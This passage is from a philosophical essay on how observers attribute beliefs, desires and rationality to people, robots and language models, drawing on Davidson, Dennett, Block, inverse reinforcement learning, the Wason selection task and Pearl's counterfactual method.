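1. She notes that a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when he can see a rabbit.
2. After enough such cases, she concludes that speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
3. She takes this as evidence that the sentence *is* true, when someone utters it, if and only if that speaker can see a rabbit.
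4. She divides sentences into words and looks for a theory that gives the conditions under which any sentence of the language is true, including sentences that she has never heard.

The third step is the difficult one, because people can hold false sentences true. If "gavagai" meant "squirrel" and these speakers regularly mistook rabbits for squirrels, she would have recorded the same exclamations. Davidson described holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", the meaning of the sentence and the speaker's beliefs. Hempel's problem therefore arises for belief and meaning, as it did for belief and desire.

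The interpreter solves this problem by holding the speaker's beliefs fixed. She assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place, unless something she knows about him makes a mistake more likely. Davidson called this assumption, along with the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are broadly consistent, the principle of charity. The principle is easiest to apply to simple remarks about things they can both see. There is more room for reasonable disagreement when the speaker talks about his ancestors or next year's weather.

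Even so, several theories will fit everything the speaker says and does. The interpreter is testing her theory as a whole, so she can change her reading of one sentence if she compensates in her reading of others. Davidson did not think that more evidence would always settle which theory is correct. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he held that if several theories of a person's beliefs explain her behaviour equally well and make her equally rational, it is indeterminate, and not just unknown, which of them is correct.

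Quine inferred that there is no fact of the matter about what people mean. Davidson thought this went too far, and compared the rival theories to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Temperature is real even though we can measure it on either scale. Similarly, on his view, a speaker's meaning is whatever structure the successful theories share. This is a good answer if we can convert one theory into another as we convert degrees. It is less clear that we always can, especially when the theories also have to attribute desires.

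### Dennett's stances

Dennett starts from prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he applies that name to anything whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. One of his examples is a computer that plays chess. There are three ways to predict its next move:

- From the *physical stance*, we work it out from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics.
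- From the *design stance*, we look at how the program is supposed to work and assume that nothing has broken.
- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win. We look for the best move and predict that it will make it.

The physical stance is the most reliable in principle, but nobody could do the calculation in practice. For a strong program, even the design stance is too slow. The intentional stance is quick but riskier, since its predictions fail whenever the computer plays badly.

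This may make beliefs too easy to attribute, a worry Dennett himself raised with the example of a lectern. We could predict that the lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we could already predict this without mentioning beliefs. For Dennett, something has beliefs only if the intentional stance gives us predictions that we could not practically get otherwise.

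In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answers the objection that this account makes beliefs a convenient fiction. He argues that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. Suppose a picture of black and white stripes has a tenth of its dots, chosen at random, in the wrong colour. We can describe it exactly by giving the stripes and then the exceptions, which in a large picture takes about half the space of a full list of dots. If half of the dots are wrong, this description saves no space and the pattern is gone.

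Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders shares by telephone. But the stockbroker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would be missing something real.

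On this view, attributions can be imperfect and still be true, just as the stripes are there despite the wrong dots. Two observers can also find different patterns in the same behaviour. One might describe the courier as conscientious and forgetful, the other as lazy but afraid of the dispatcher, and each might be wrong about her on different days. If their descriptions do equally well overall, Dennett sees no deeper fact that would make one of them right. The descriptions differ more than Davidson's two temperature scales do, because the two observers will sometimes predict different outcomes.

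### Block's look-up table

Davidson and Dennett are the usual examples of interpretationists, who hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that we can best make sense of by attributing them. Representationalists, of whom Jerry Fodor is the best known, hold instead that a believer must have inner states that carry the contents of its beliefs and cause its behaviour.

Hempel remarks that if a man believes that seven and five make twelve, we would surely say he also believes that seven speckled hens and five more make twelve speckled hens, even if he never thinks about it. It is hard to believe that he has a separate inner state for the hens. Dennett reports a similar case from computing, in which a programmer complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, but nothing inside the program had that content. Fodor could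 reply that these are beliefs only in a derivative sense, and that the beliefs that cause behaviour are those the agent represents.

Hempel notes that a person may accept one of two logically equivalent statements and reject the other. Representationalists can easily explain this, because the two statements can correspond to different inner states. Interpretationists can point out that the person's behaviour differs too, since she says yes to one and no to the other. But they still need to explain how she can believe only one of them when both are true in the same circumstances.

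Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the most famous argument against the interpretationists. Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument applies equally to belief:

1. If interpretationism is true, anything that behaves like a believer, and would do so whatever we said to it, has beliefs.
2. There are only finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour.
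3. In principle, a team of programmers could list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine.
4. After each remark, the machine could find a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and type the next reply in it.
5. The machine would then answer as sensibly as a person, whatever we typed during the hour.
6. So, if interpretationism is true, the machine has beliefs.
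7. But it has none. All the thinking was done by the programmers, and Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster.
8. So interpretationism is false, and whether something has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

Dennett's reply concerns the third premise. Suppose we type 5,000 characters in the hour, with only two sensible choices on average for each. There are then 2 to the power of 5,000 things we might type, a number with more than 1,500 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. No machine could store a reply to each of our possible messages, so anything that can hold such a conversation must work out its replies from a much smaller store of information. Dennett concludes that sensible conversation is excellent evidence of a mind.

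Block can accept all of this. Interpretationism is a claim about what it *is* to have beliefs, so it must be true of any possible machine, including those too big to build. Similarly, defining a triangle as any shape drawn in blue ink would be wrong even if every triangle we had ever seen were blue.

This seems right, and it means that Dennett has defended a test for belief rather than a definition of it. His defence also helps Block a little. If the test works because only things with the right kind of inner organisation can pass it, that organisation seems to matter. This does not show that Fodor is right, because a system could work out its replies efficiently without having a separate inner state for each of its beliefs.

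An interpretationist might instead reject another premise. Davidson could say that the machine does not behave like a believer, because no rabbit ever causes it to say "rabbit", so an interpreter would have nothing to connect its words to. Block would then reply by giving the machine a camera and a longer list. Someone could also reject premise 7 and say that the machine does have beliefs, arguing that we think otherwise only because we imagine something like a jukebox, when the machine would be unimaginably bigger. But its size does not obviously help, since each reply would still come from one entry that somebody else had written. The argument seems to succeed against the view that behaviour is all there is to having beliefs, but it leaves open how much the interpretationist has to add about a believer's internal workings.

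### When every behaviour has an explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we could not work out what a person wants from her behavior alone, even if we knew what she would do in every possible situation. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries to infer a person's goals from her actions. Most such methods assume that people always or usually choose the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the case where the computer must also infer how rational the person is.

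They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the agent if *p*, applied to *R*, yields exactly what she does. It is easy to see that every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner could be one that produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards are. For the courier, the pairs that fit include these:

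| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She always picks the action she wants most |
| To avoid exactly what she does in each situation | She always picks the action she wants least |
| Nothing | She acts as she does regardless of her wants |
| Prompt deliveries, safety, time with her friend, and so on | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human failings |

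When too many theories fit the evidence, the usual remedy is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. With a few more lines, the program for the simplest pair that fits the courier could run the planner on the reward function and so produce her behaviour. With another few lines, it could describe a reward function that gives one point for that behaviour and nothing for anything else, together with a planner that picks whatever scores highest. The pair in the first row of the table is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Similar steps show the same for the second and third rows.

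We cannot even use simplicity to decide whether the fourth row gives her wants correctly or in reverse. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner aim for the lowest score, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. These results assume a programming language in which such steps are short. We could design a language in which the right answer was a single character, but only if we already knew the right answer.

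Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair in the fourth row is much more complicated than the other three. It has to describe human irrationality in detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the description has to include the observer's own standards.

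Pairs that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable in the way Fahrenheit and Celsius are, because the choice between them can affect how we should help someone. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, if two theories agree in every prediction, we can use either. But suppose that someone wants to do the courier a favour. If she wants to deliver parcels, he should clear the road for her. If she wants the opposite and is a perfect failure at getting what she wants, he should block the road.

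Davidson's principle of charity rules out the courier in the second row, who is as irrational as it is possible to be, and most people would agree that nobody could be like her. The principle does not rule out the courier in the first row, who is perfectly rational, but describing her this way explains nothing. We ask why she turned off and learn only that she wanted to, and we would have learned the same if she had driven into a lake. To exclude her, we have to assume something about what people are likely to want as well as how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they infer that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

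In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) aim to give a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, and reach a related result about beliefs and goals together. In their model, an observer attributes to a system a picture of its surroundings and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system behaves as it should to make success most likely if the picture were accurate. The picture need not resemble the system's real surroundings at all.

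Every system, not just an agent, has at least one permissible attribution. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, one such attribution makes its actual behaviour better than anything else it could do. On this attribution, the system believes it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues accept that this would rarely be a useful explanation, and that their model does not yet show why some attributions are better than others. Dennett uses that difference to distinguish a chess player from a lectern.

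Their model adds a rule for how beliefs should change. Suppose the courier has to get a message to a customer who is at home with probability 0.9 and otherwise at the office. The courier leaves a message at the house, which the customer will hear if she is there, and then makes one more call. That call should be to the office, although the customer is probably at home, because a customer at home already has the message. Someone who saw only the second call might conclude that the courier believed the customer was at the office. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute beliefs in this way to an ideal agent without limits on memory or reasoning. The observer treats the agent as updating its beliefs by Bayes's rule on what it has seen, plus the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. What the agent seems to believe therefore depends partly on what it is trying to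 do.

### How people choose

In practice, people do not consider couriers who want to fail. In *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to judge explanations of everyday behaviour. In one scenario, Lori comes to a meeting and sits next to Alice and as far as possible from Carol. Perhaps she wanted to sit near Alice, far from Carol, or both. Or she may have wanted to sit far from Alice but did not know where Alice would sit. The last explanation gives her the opposite desire and reconciles it with her choice of seat by assuming she lacked knowledge.

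Jern and colleagues proposed that people judge such explanations by their rational support and their simplicity. Rational support is how likely Lori would be to choose that seat if the explanation were true, and it corresponds to the dispatcher's 0.9 and 0.1. Simplicity makes wanting to be near Alice a better explanation than wanting to be near Alice and far from Carol. People's judgements reflected both criteria when the explanations differed in whom someone liked or disliked, but only rational support seemed to matter when they differed in what someone knew.

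People's reliance on simplicity does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The people in these experiments were comparing a few explanations that already made sense of Lori as a normal person, and simplicity can help them choose among those.

Even when we are sure what someone believes, we have to decide which beliefs to mention. The courier believes that the station is open, that her motorcycle has two wheels, and that it is Tuesday, but only the first would help the dispatcher. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied this choice with 41 participants, who watched a character in a simple computer game search boxes for the keys it needed to reach a treasure chest. The participants then ranked three statements by how likely they would be to use each one to describe the character's beliefs.

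Ying and colleagues compared these rankings with three measures. Accuracy was how likely the statement was to be true, given what the character had done. Informativity was how much a listener would learn from the statement if they could see the boxes but had not drawn any conclusions from the character's movements. Causal relevance was how much difference the belief made to what the character did. If the character walks to box 1, "it thinks there is a blue key in box 1" scores high on causal relevance, while "it believes box 2 is empty" scores low, even if it is almost certainly true.

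Causal relevance predicted the participants' average rankings best, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy alone, 0.43 for informativity alone and 0.68 for the two combined. This gives some support to Davidson's view that we cite a belief because it made a difference, even though nobody had asked the participants for an explanation. The support is not decisive, because causal relevance often favoured the same statements as accuracy and informativity combined.

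Unlike the dispatcher, the participants also knew that the character wanted the treasure, so they could infer its beliefs from its movements, much as Hempel suggested. In one scene, the character walked past a nearer box to look in a farther one. The causal measure gave a low score to the statement that it believed the red key was in one box or the other, because a rational player with that belief would have tried the nearer box first. The participants ranked the statement differently, perhaps because they understood the "or" in some other way, or because they allowed the character to be a little inefficient.

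## How much rationality the explanation has to assume

The dispatcher allowed a one in ten chance that his courier would take the longer road even though it served none of her goals. He assumed she was rational, but not perfectly rational. Philosophers disagree about how much rationality we have to assume to explain someone's actions by her reasons, and they have defended three main answers.

The strongest assumption is that the person is ideally coherent, meaning that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, never contradicts herself, and always does what is best given what she believes and wants. No human being could manage this. Suppose her beliefs are built out of a hundred simple statements, each of them true or false. The obvious way to check that her beliefs are consistent is to go through the 2^100 possible combinations of true and false, which could take about 3,000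 times the age of the universe at a billion combinations a second. Chater and Oaksford (2000) point out in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* that logic, probability theory and decision theory all become unmanageable for complex problems.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Cherniak asks for much less. On his view, someone with beliefs and desires must draw some of the conclusions that follow from her beliefs, remove some of the contradictions among them, and do some of the things that would serve her desires. If she did none of this, attributing beliefs and desires to her would not help us predict anything. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), he adds that we cannot judge how rational a person is without a theory of her memory, because people keep their beliefs in separate compartments. A courier may know that the filling station closes early on Wednesdays and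 that today is Wednesday, but still ride there in the evening because she never connects the two facts.

The third assumption is the principle of humanity, by which we attribute to people the errors we would make in their place. Siantonas (2023) traces the principle of charity from Neil Wilson through Quine and Davidson to Richard Grandy, who proposed humanity as an improvement on it. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man he is looking at is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher out in the garden. An interpreter trying to attribute true beliefs to Paul would decide that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy thinks this is absurd, since Paul knows nothing about that man and any of us could have made his mistake. Davidson's version of charity, in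 which we consider what we would believe in the speaker's place, is close to Grandy's principle.

### Weakness of will

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's better judgement. Demeulenaere (2014), in *Are there many types of rationality?*, mentions people who smoke although they would prefer not to. Suppose a woman has concluded that, all things considered, she should not smoke after dinner, but then does so without having changed her mind.

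If we assume ideal coherence, we have to predict that a smoker who thinks it best not to smoke won't do it. When she does, we have to suppose that she thought smoking was best at the moment she lit up. Socrates held that this always happens. It may happen sometimes, but it is hard to believe of a smoker who tells herself as she lights up that she is making a mistake.

She can lapse and still be minimally rational, as long as her judgement makes a difference on other occasions, for example if she has stopped buying cigarettes or refuses a second one. If she smoked whenever she could and never tried to prevent it, we would doubt that she had reached this judgement at all. But assuming only minimal rationality, we can't predict whether she will smoke tonight. The principle of humanity lets us predict that she will probably smoke if someone leaves a packet on the table, because most of us are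 likely to give in when a pleasure is within reach and the harm is years away. The prediction depends on how closely we resemble her, so an observer who has never craved a cigarette may get it wrong.

Like Davidson's paint drinker, the smoker still acts for a reason, which is the pleasure of smoking. According to Davidson, she lacks a reason for acting on this reason when she thinks others outweigh it. The good reasons account therefore explains why she smoked, but not why she smoked instead of abstaining. To explain that, we need something like the strength of her craving, which she does not regard as a point in favour of smoking.

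Acting against one's judgement may not always be irrational. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Irrationality*, asks whether it could ever be rational, and a standard example in this debate is Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when he gets the chance, he lies to protect him. If Huck's affection for Jim makes him sensitive to reasons that his moral opinions leave out, he acts more reasonably than if he had followed his judgement.

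### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 2 and 7. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The logically correct answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 2 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to go with even numbers too. Chater and Oaksford report these typical results:

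| Cards chosen | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A and 2 | 46% |
| A only | 33% |
| A, 2 and 7 | 7% |
| A and 7 (correct) | 4% |

Ideally coherent people would all choose A and 7, so the assumption of ideal coherence is false for the 96% who did not. The assumption of minimal rationality is consistent with the results, because at least 90% of people turned over the A, which shows that they understood part of what the rule implies. But it would have been equally consistent with most people choosing A and K.

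An observer who follows the principle of humanity will ask which cards she would turn over herself. If she would choose A and 2, she will correctly predict the most common answer, but she will not have explained it, because her own choice is just as puzzling. A logician who solves the card problem at once will predict the wrong answer unless she can imagine never having studied logic.

People do better when the rule is about what someone must do. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." More people see that they should check the cards marked "blood" and "no gloves", although the logic is the same as in the task with letters and numbers. Their mistakes in that task therefore can't be due to a general inability to see what would break a rule.

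### Boudon and the rain ritual

Boudon explained beliefs that seem strange to outsiders by the good reasons people had for holding them. According to Opp, Boudon counted reasons as good if most people with the same information and the same interest in the question would endorse them. This standard is very close to the principle of humanity.

One of his examples comes from Émile Durkheim, who wrote about Aboriginal groups in central Australia that held rituals to bring rain. They knew that plants need water, but they did not have the scientific knowledge that tells us rituals cannot produce it. Boudon thought that they had four good reasons to go on believing in the rituals:

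1. They held them in the season when rain was likely, so rain often followed.
2. When it did not, they could suppose that someone had performed the ritual wrongly.
3. Everyday experience had taught them that something which works only some of the time is still worth trying. We do not give up telephoning people because one call goes unanswered.
4. They could blame a failure on the sorcery of a hostile group.

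The belief is false, but scientists also infer causes from what regularly follows what, and they do not abandon a theory the first time it fails.

Opp objects that Boudon never says how to identify the reasons that actually produced a belief. Suppose some Swiss tennis fans believe that Roger Federer will win the next Wimbledon. They also believe that he was recently among the top five players, that he is better on grass than the others, that unemployment is lower in Switzerland than in Britain, and that he is married. We would all pick the first two of these as their reasons, but Boudon's theory gives no basis for that choice. A sociologist can therefore always find some other belief to explain the one she is studying, and if she finds none, she can say that she hasn't looked hard enough. Boudon also allows for irrational causes, which makes the problem worse because he gives no rule for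 when to appeal to them.

Opp also has a rival explanation of the belief in rain rituals. People find it unpleasant to disagree with their friends, and adopting a friend's belief is usually easier than losing the friend. Someone might believe in the ritual for this reason, or because he fears what the others would do if he didn't. All four of Boudon's reasons could be available to him and play no part in his belief. Opp's explanation might account for how the belief spreads, though not for why the group came to share this belief in the first place.

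When the sociologist Gianluca Manzo raised a similar objection, Boudon replied that a reconstruction of someone's reasons is a theory, and that if it rests on facts and acceptable laws, anyone who dislikes it should find a better one. Manzo (2012), in *Reason-based explanations and analytical sociology*, answers that such theories can then be tested after the event but do not tell us in advance which reasons people will have. He suggests looking for "reason triggers", circumstances that regularly lead people to particular reasons. For example, when a bad outcome is rare, people may have good reason to overestimate how well they avoid the risk.

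Boudon's reply works fairly well for the ritual. If the ritual's timing matters, groups that hold it in dry months should have less confidence in it, and Opp's explanation does not imply this. But the reply does not work for the general theory, which is little more than advice to look for reasons first.

### Errors that may be good solutions

The psychologist John Anderson developed a method that does make predictions in advance, which he called rational analysis. It has six steps:

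1. State the goal of the mental process under study.
2. Describe the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computing power.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this with what people do.
6. Revise the theory and repeat.

People who do badly on a laboratory task may be applying a good solution to a problem they normally face. Chater and Oaksford argue that this happens with Wason's card puzzle. Suppose you want to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could usefully ask people who have eaten tripe how they feel, and ask people who feel sick what they have eaten. You would learn little by questioning people who feel fine, because hardly any of them will have eaten tripe. In the puzzle, the 2 corresponds to the people who feel sick and the 7 to those who feel fine.

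To make this exact, they compare two hypotheses, that the rule is true and that letters and numbers are unrelated. They measure a person's uncertainty between the hypotheses *H* by the formula

−Σ P(*H*) × log₂ P(*H*)

If the two are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The value of turning over a card is how much we expect it to reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose that a tenth of cards have a vowel and a fifth have an even number. If the rule is true, there is certainly an even number behind the A. If letters and numbers are unrelated, the chance of one is 0.2. Finding an even number would therefore raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.83, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. An odd number would refute the rule and leave none. Overall, the chance of an even number is 0.6, so the uncertainty left will on average be 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits, and turning over the A gains 0.61.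 The same calculation for the other cards gives the third column of this table:

| Card | Share of people who chose it | Gain in bits, if 10% have vowels and 20% even numbers | Gain in bits, if 20% have vowels and 50% even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at least 90% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 2 | at least 53% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 7 | at least 11% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| K | at most 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When vowels and even numbers are rare, the order of the gains matches the order of people's choices, so choosing the 2 looks sensible. But when half the cards have even numbers, the 7 has a larger gain than the 2. Since half of all numbers are even, the last column is probably closer to the truth about Wason's cards. Chater and Oaksford's explanation therefore depends on people assuming in the laboratory, as they do in everyday life, that the properties in a rule are rare. In a typical rule, such as "if it's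 a raven, it's black", both are rare, because most things are neither ravens nor black. The explanation is plausible, and researchers can test it by making it obvious to people that the properties are common. The calculation does not explain why a third of people chose only the A.

Rational analysis faces a version of Opp's objection, since any behaviour would be the best available under strange enough assumptions about someone's goals and surroundings. Chater and Oaksford reply that the assumptions have to be simple, independently plausible and consistent with what else we know. Their reply is better than Boudon's because their assumptions yield numerical predictions that could have turned out wrong.

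It is less clear that they have found the *person's* reasons for turning over the 2. They call the calculation a tool for the theorist and compare it to aerodynamics, which helps explain why birds can fly although birds know nothing about it. The calculation shows that choosing the 2 would be reasonable in everyday conditions, but not that anyone chose it because she took it to be informative.

Chater and Oaksford do not want to apply the method to everything that works well. A stomach may digest food as efficiently as possible, but they deny that it is rational, because it has no beliefs and makes no decisions. That seems right, but the method's six steps do not mention beliefs, so Chater and Oaksford must have some other way of telling which systems have them.

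### When to stop looking for reasons

Critics can also stop looking for good reasons too early. The Azande of central Africa believed that a witch's sons are witches. This seems to imply that everyone in a witch's clan is a witch, but the Azande denied that. When the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard pointed out the inconsistency, they were not troubled, and he called their indifference irrational. *Zande Sorites* (2014) compares his argument to the ancient puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. Most of us reject this conclusion and keep using the word "heap", even though we cannot say which step is wrong.

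Peter Winch drew a more radical conclusion from the Azande. In Overing's summary, Winch argued that our sense of reality depends on the conventions of our language, so communities with unrelated languages may have rationalities that nobody can compare. If so, we could not ask what errors we would make in the Azande's place, but the comparison with heaps suggests that we can.

Sometimes the best explanation of a decision is a cause that was not one of the person's reasons. Demeulenaere cites a study, reported by Daniel Kahneman, in which parole judges were more severe when they were hungrier. The judges had reasons for each decision, but no judge would think that his own hunger counted against a prisoner, so hunger could explain the difference in severity only as a cause. However, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers tended to have their hearings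 just before the judges' breaks, so the pattern may have come from differences between the cases rather than from hunger.

A reasonable policy is to keep looking for reasons as long as the reasons we find correctly predict how the person's behaviour will change in new cases. We should turn to a mechanical explanation when the behaviour varies with something the person could not take to be relevant.

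Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, extend this question to language models. They ask how such impressive systems can behave in such apparently irrational ways, and compare the puzzle to the one social scientists face when studying other cultures. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, which allow more than one kind of explanation. They think these approaches also help us recognise when it is appropriate to call behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

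The ideal standard is not much help in identifying which errors have an explanation in terms of reasons. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) compares the reasoning of eight models with the reasoning that would best serve the values they are supposed to pursue. All eight fell short across six benchmarks, as people would too.

The selection task is more informative. Abe and colleagues gave 160 versions of it to nine models with publicly available weights, most of them released in 2025. Every model did better with rules about what someone must do than with arbitrary rules, as people do. One of the strongest, gpt-oss-120b, solved all the versions with rules about what someone must do and 70% of those with arbitrary rules, while fewer than 10% of people solve the standard version.

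The weaker models' errors had an odd pattern. When a rule about duty had the form "if *p*, then *q*", the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card showing *q* to be false in 55% of cases. When the rule was "if *p*, then not *q*", it chose the card showing *q* to be true in 95% of cases. A simpler explanation than the word "not" making the model more logical is that the model tends to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Under the second rule, the card showing *q* is both mentioned and correct.

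Psychologists call this tendency matching bias and have found it in people too. Chater and Oaksford can offer a rival explanation for people's matching bias when the rules are arbitrary. Most things are not ravens, so a rule that ends in "not" usually ends in a common property, and for common properties the card that could refute the rule is the more informative one. This explanation is less convincing for duties, where the task is to find people who break the rule rather than to test whether it is true.

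Other errors may be good solutions to the problem a model is trained to solve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead models to produce plausible falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. In Anderson's terms, the model is adapted to a goal that differs from ours. Researchers have already turned to mechanisms to explain a third group of errors. Language models, like people, tend to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause in the models' internal representations.

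### Beliefs without the rationality assumption

Dennett's intentional stance combines two assumptions, that a system has beliefs and desires and that it will act rationally on them. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that people can make either assumption without the other. Someone using Anderson's method assumes only rationality, taking a system's behaviour to be the best available without attributing beliefs to it.

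To show that the first is possible without the second, Datteri imagines a robotic vacuum cleaner that wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. An observer could connect these states to its behaviour in several ways:

- It does whatever is most rational given its beliefs and desires.
- It does whatever is least rational.
- If it wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.

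The third rule happens to produce sensible behaviour, but the observer can use it without knowing this. He could just as easily use a rule on which the robot reasons badly, for example by inferring "*a*" from "*b*" and "if *a*, then *b*". Datteri suggests that using such rules is a kind of design stance that includes mental states, and that ordinary people may well take this stance towards robots.

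Experiments have mostly failed to distinguish these possibilities. In one questionnaire, people look at photographs of a robot playing cards and say whether it was trying to cheat or had momentarily lost its balance. Someone who chooses the first answer has attributed a desire to the robot, but her answer doesn't show whether she expects the robot to act rationally on that desire.

Datteri contrasts this with a 1995 study of one-year-olds by György Gergely and colleagues. One group of infants repeatedly saw a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its destination. Another group saw it take the same path when the obstacle was not in the way. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it went straight, which suggests that they expected it to take the shortest route available.

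In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) similarly separate thought from rationality. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang had argued from considerations about rationality that language models do not think. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that if the models do think, they probably do so only by association, in a way that is neither rational nor irrational.

Davidson would doubt that the separation can be complete. We say that the vacuum cleaner believes the docking station is in the kitchen because it is in a state that, together with a desire to recharge, sends it to the kitchen. If the same state sent it to the bathroom when it wanted to recharge, and led it to conclude that the kitchen had no docking station, it is hard to see why we should call that state a belief that the docking station is in the kitchen. Datteri does not have to answer this objection, because he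 is asking what observers assume, not what it takes to have a belief. A system can have beliefs while following a few bad rules, but most of its rules have to make sense, which is roughly what Cherniak required.

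## What the agent would have done otherwise

Anyone who explains an action by a belief and a desire is committed to counterfactuals, claims about what the agent would have done if something had been different. For example, if the courier had believed her tank was full, she would have kept to the short road, other things being equal.

Counterfactuals also account for much of an explanation's usefulness. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, start from the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They measure an explanation's quality by how much it helps the listener choose what to do. If the courier turned off for fuel, the dispatcher can prevent the next detour by filling her tank, but that won't help if she turned off to see her friend.

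Shachter and Heckerman, in *Why did they do that?*, argue that to explain a choice we need to know what alternatives the person had, what she thought each would lead to, and how much she valued the results. In their example, a driver on a short errand decides whether to pay for parking. If only money matters to her, she should pay when

probability of a fine × cost of the fine > cost of parking

Suppose parking costs £4, a fine costs £60, and a driver thinks she has a one in ten chance of being fined if she doesn't pay for parking. She expects to lose £6 by not paying, so she pays. If she had put the chance at one in twenty, she would have expected to lose £3 and would not have paid. She also would not have paid if she had known of free parking round the corner. But a driver who hates parking without paying might pay however small the chance of a fine, and then the risk of a fine would not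 be her reason.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard method for working out what would have happened. It uses a structural causal model, which contains background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and other variables, whose values depend on the rest according to fixed rules. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the background facts from what actually happened.
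2. Change one thing, by replacing the rule for that variable with the value we are asking about. Leave the other rules and the background facts alone.
3. Work out the result.

Suppose the courier takes the longer road exactly when she believes her tank is low or wants to see her friend at the station. On 20% of days she believes the tank is low, on 10% she wants to see her friend, and the two are independent. The dispatcher knows only that she took the longer road today. Would she have taken it if she had believed her tank was full?

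For the first step, he works out that she takes the longer road on 28% of days, which is 20% plus 10%, minus the 2% when both reasons apply. She always takes it when she wants to see her friend, so the probability that today was one of those days is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 0.36. For the second step, he sets her belief to "full" and leaves her feelings about her friend as they were. For the third step, he uses the fact that with a full tank she would have taken the longer road only to see her friend, so the probability that she would still have taken it is about 0.36.

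If he had skipped the first step, he would have got 0.10, which answers the different question of how often she would take the longer road if he filled her tank every morning. If he now learns that she did believe the tank was low, the detour is no longer evidence that she wanted to see her friend, and his answer to the original question also falls to 0.10.

The second step stops him from reasoning backwards. If she had believed the tank was full, perhaps she would have filled it that morning, set out late, and taken whichever road was fastest. But this does not help him find out what her belief contributed to the detour.

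Changing one thing in a rational person is harder than in a machine, because her beliefs depend on each other. If we change only her belief about the tank, she thinks it is full while looking at a needle that points to empty, and it is hard to know what she would do. It is better to change something a little earlier, by supposing that the needle had stuck at "full". Changing the fuel itself might not work, since a courier whose gauge has stuck at "empty" would turn off even with a full tank.

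An attitude can also pass this test without being the agent's reason. If Davidson's climber had not wanted to be rid of the weight, he would have kept hold of the rope, but this desire was not his reason for letting go. So Davidson's "because" requires more than a true counterfactual.

### When either reason would have been enough

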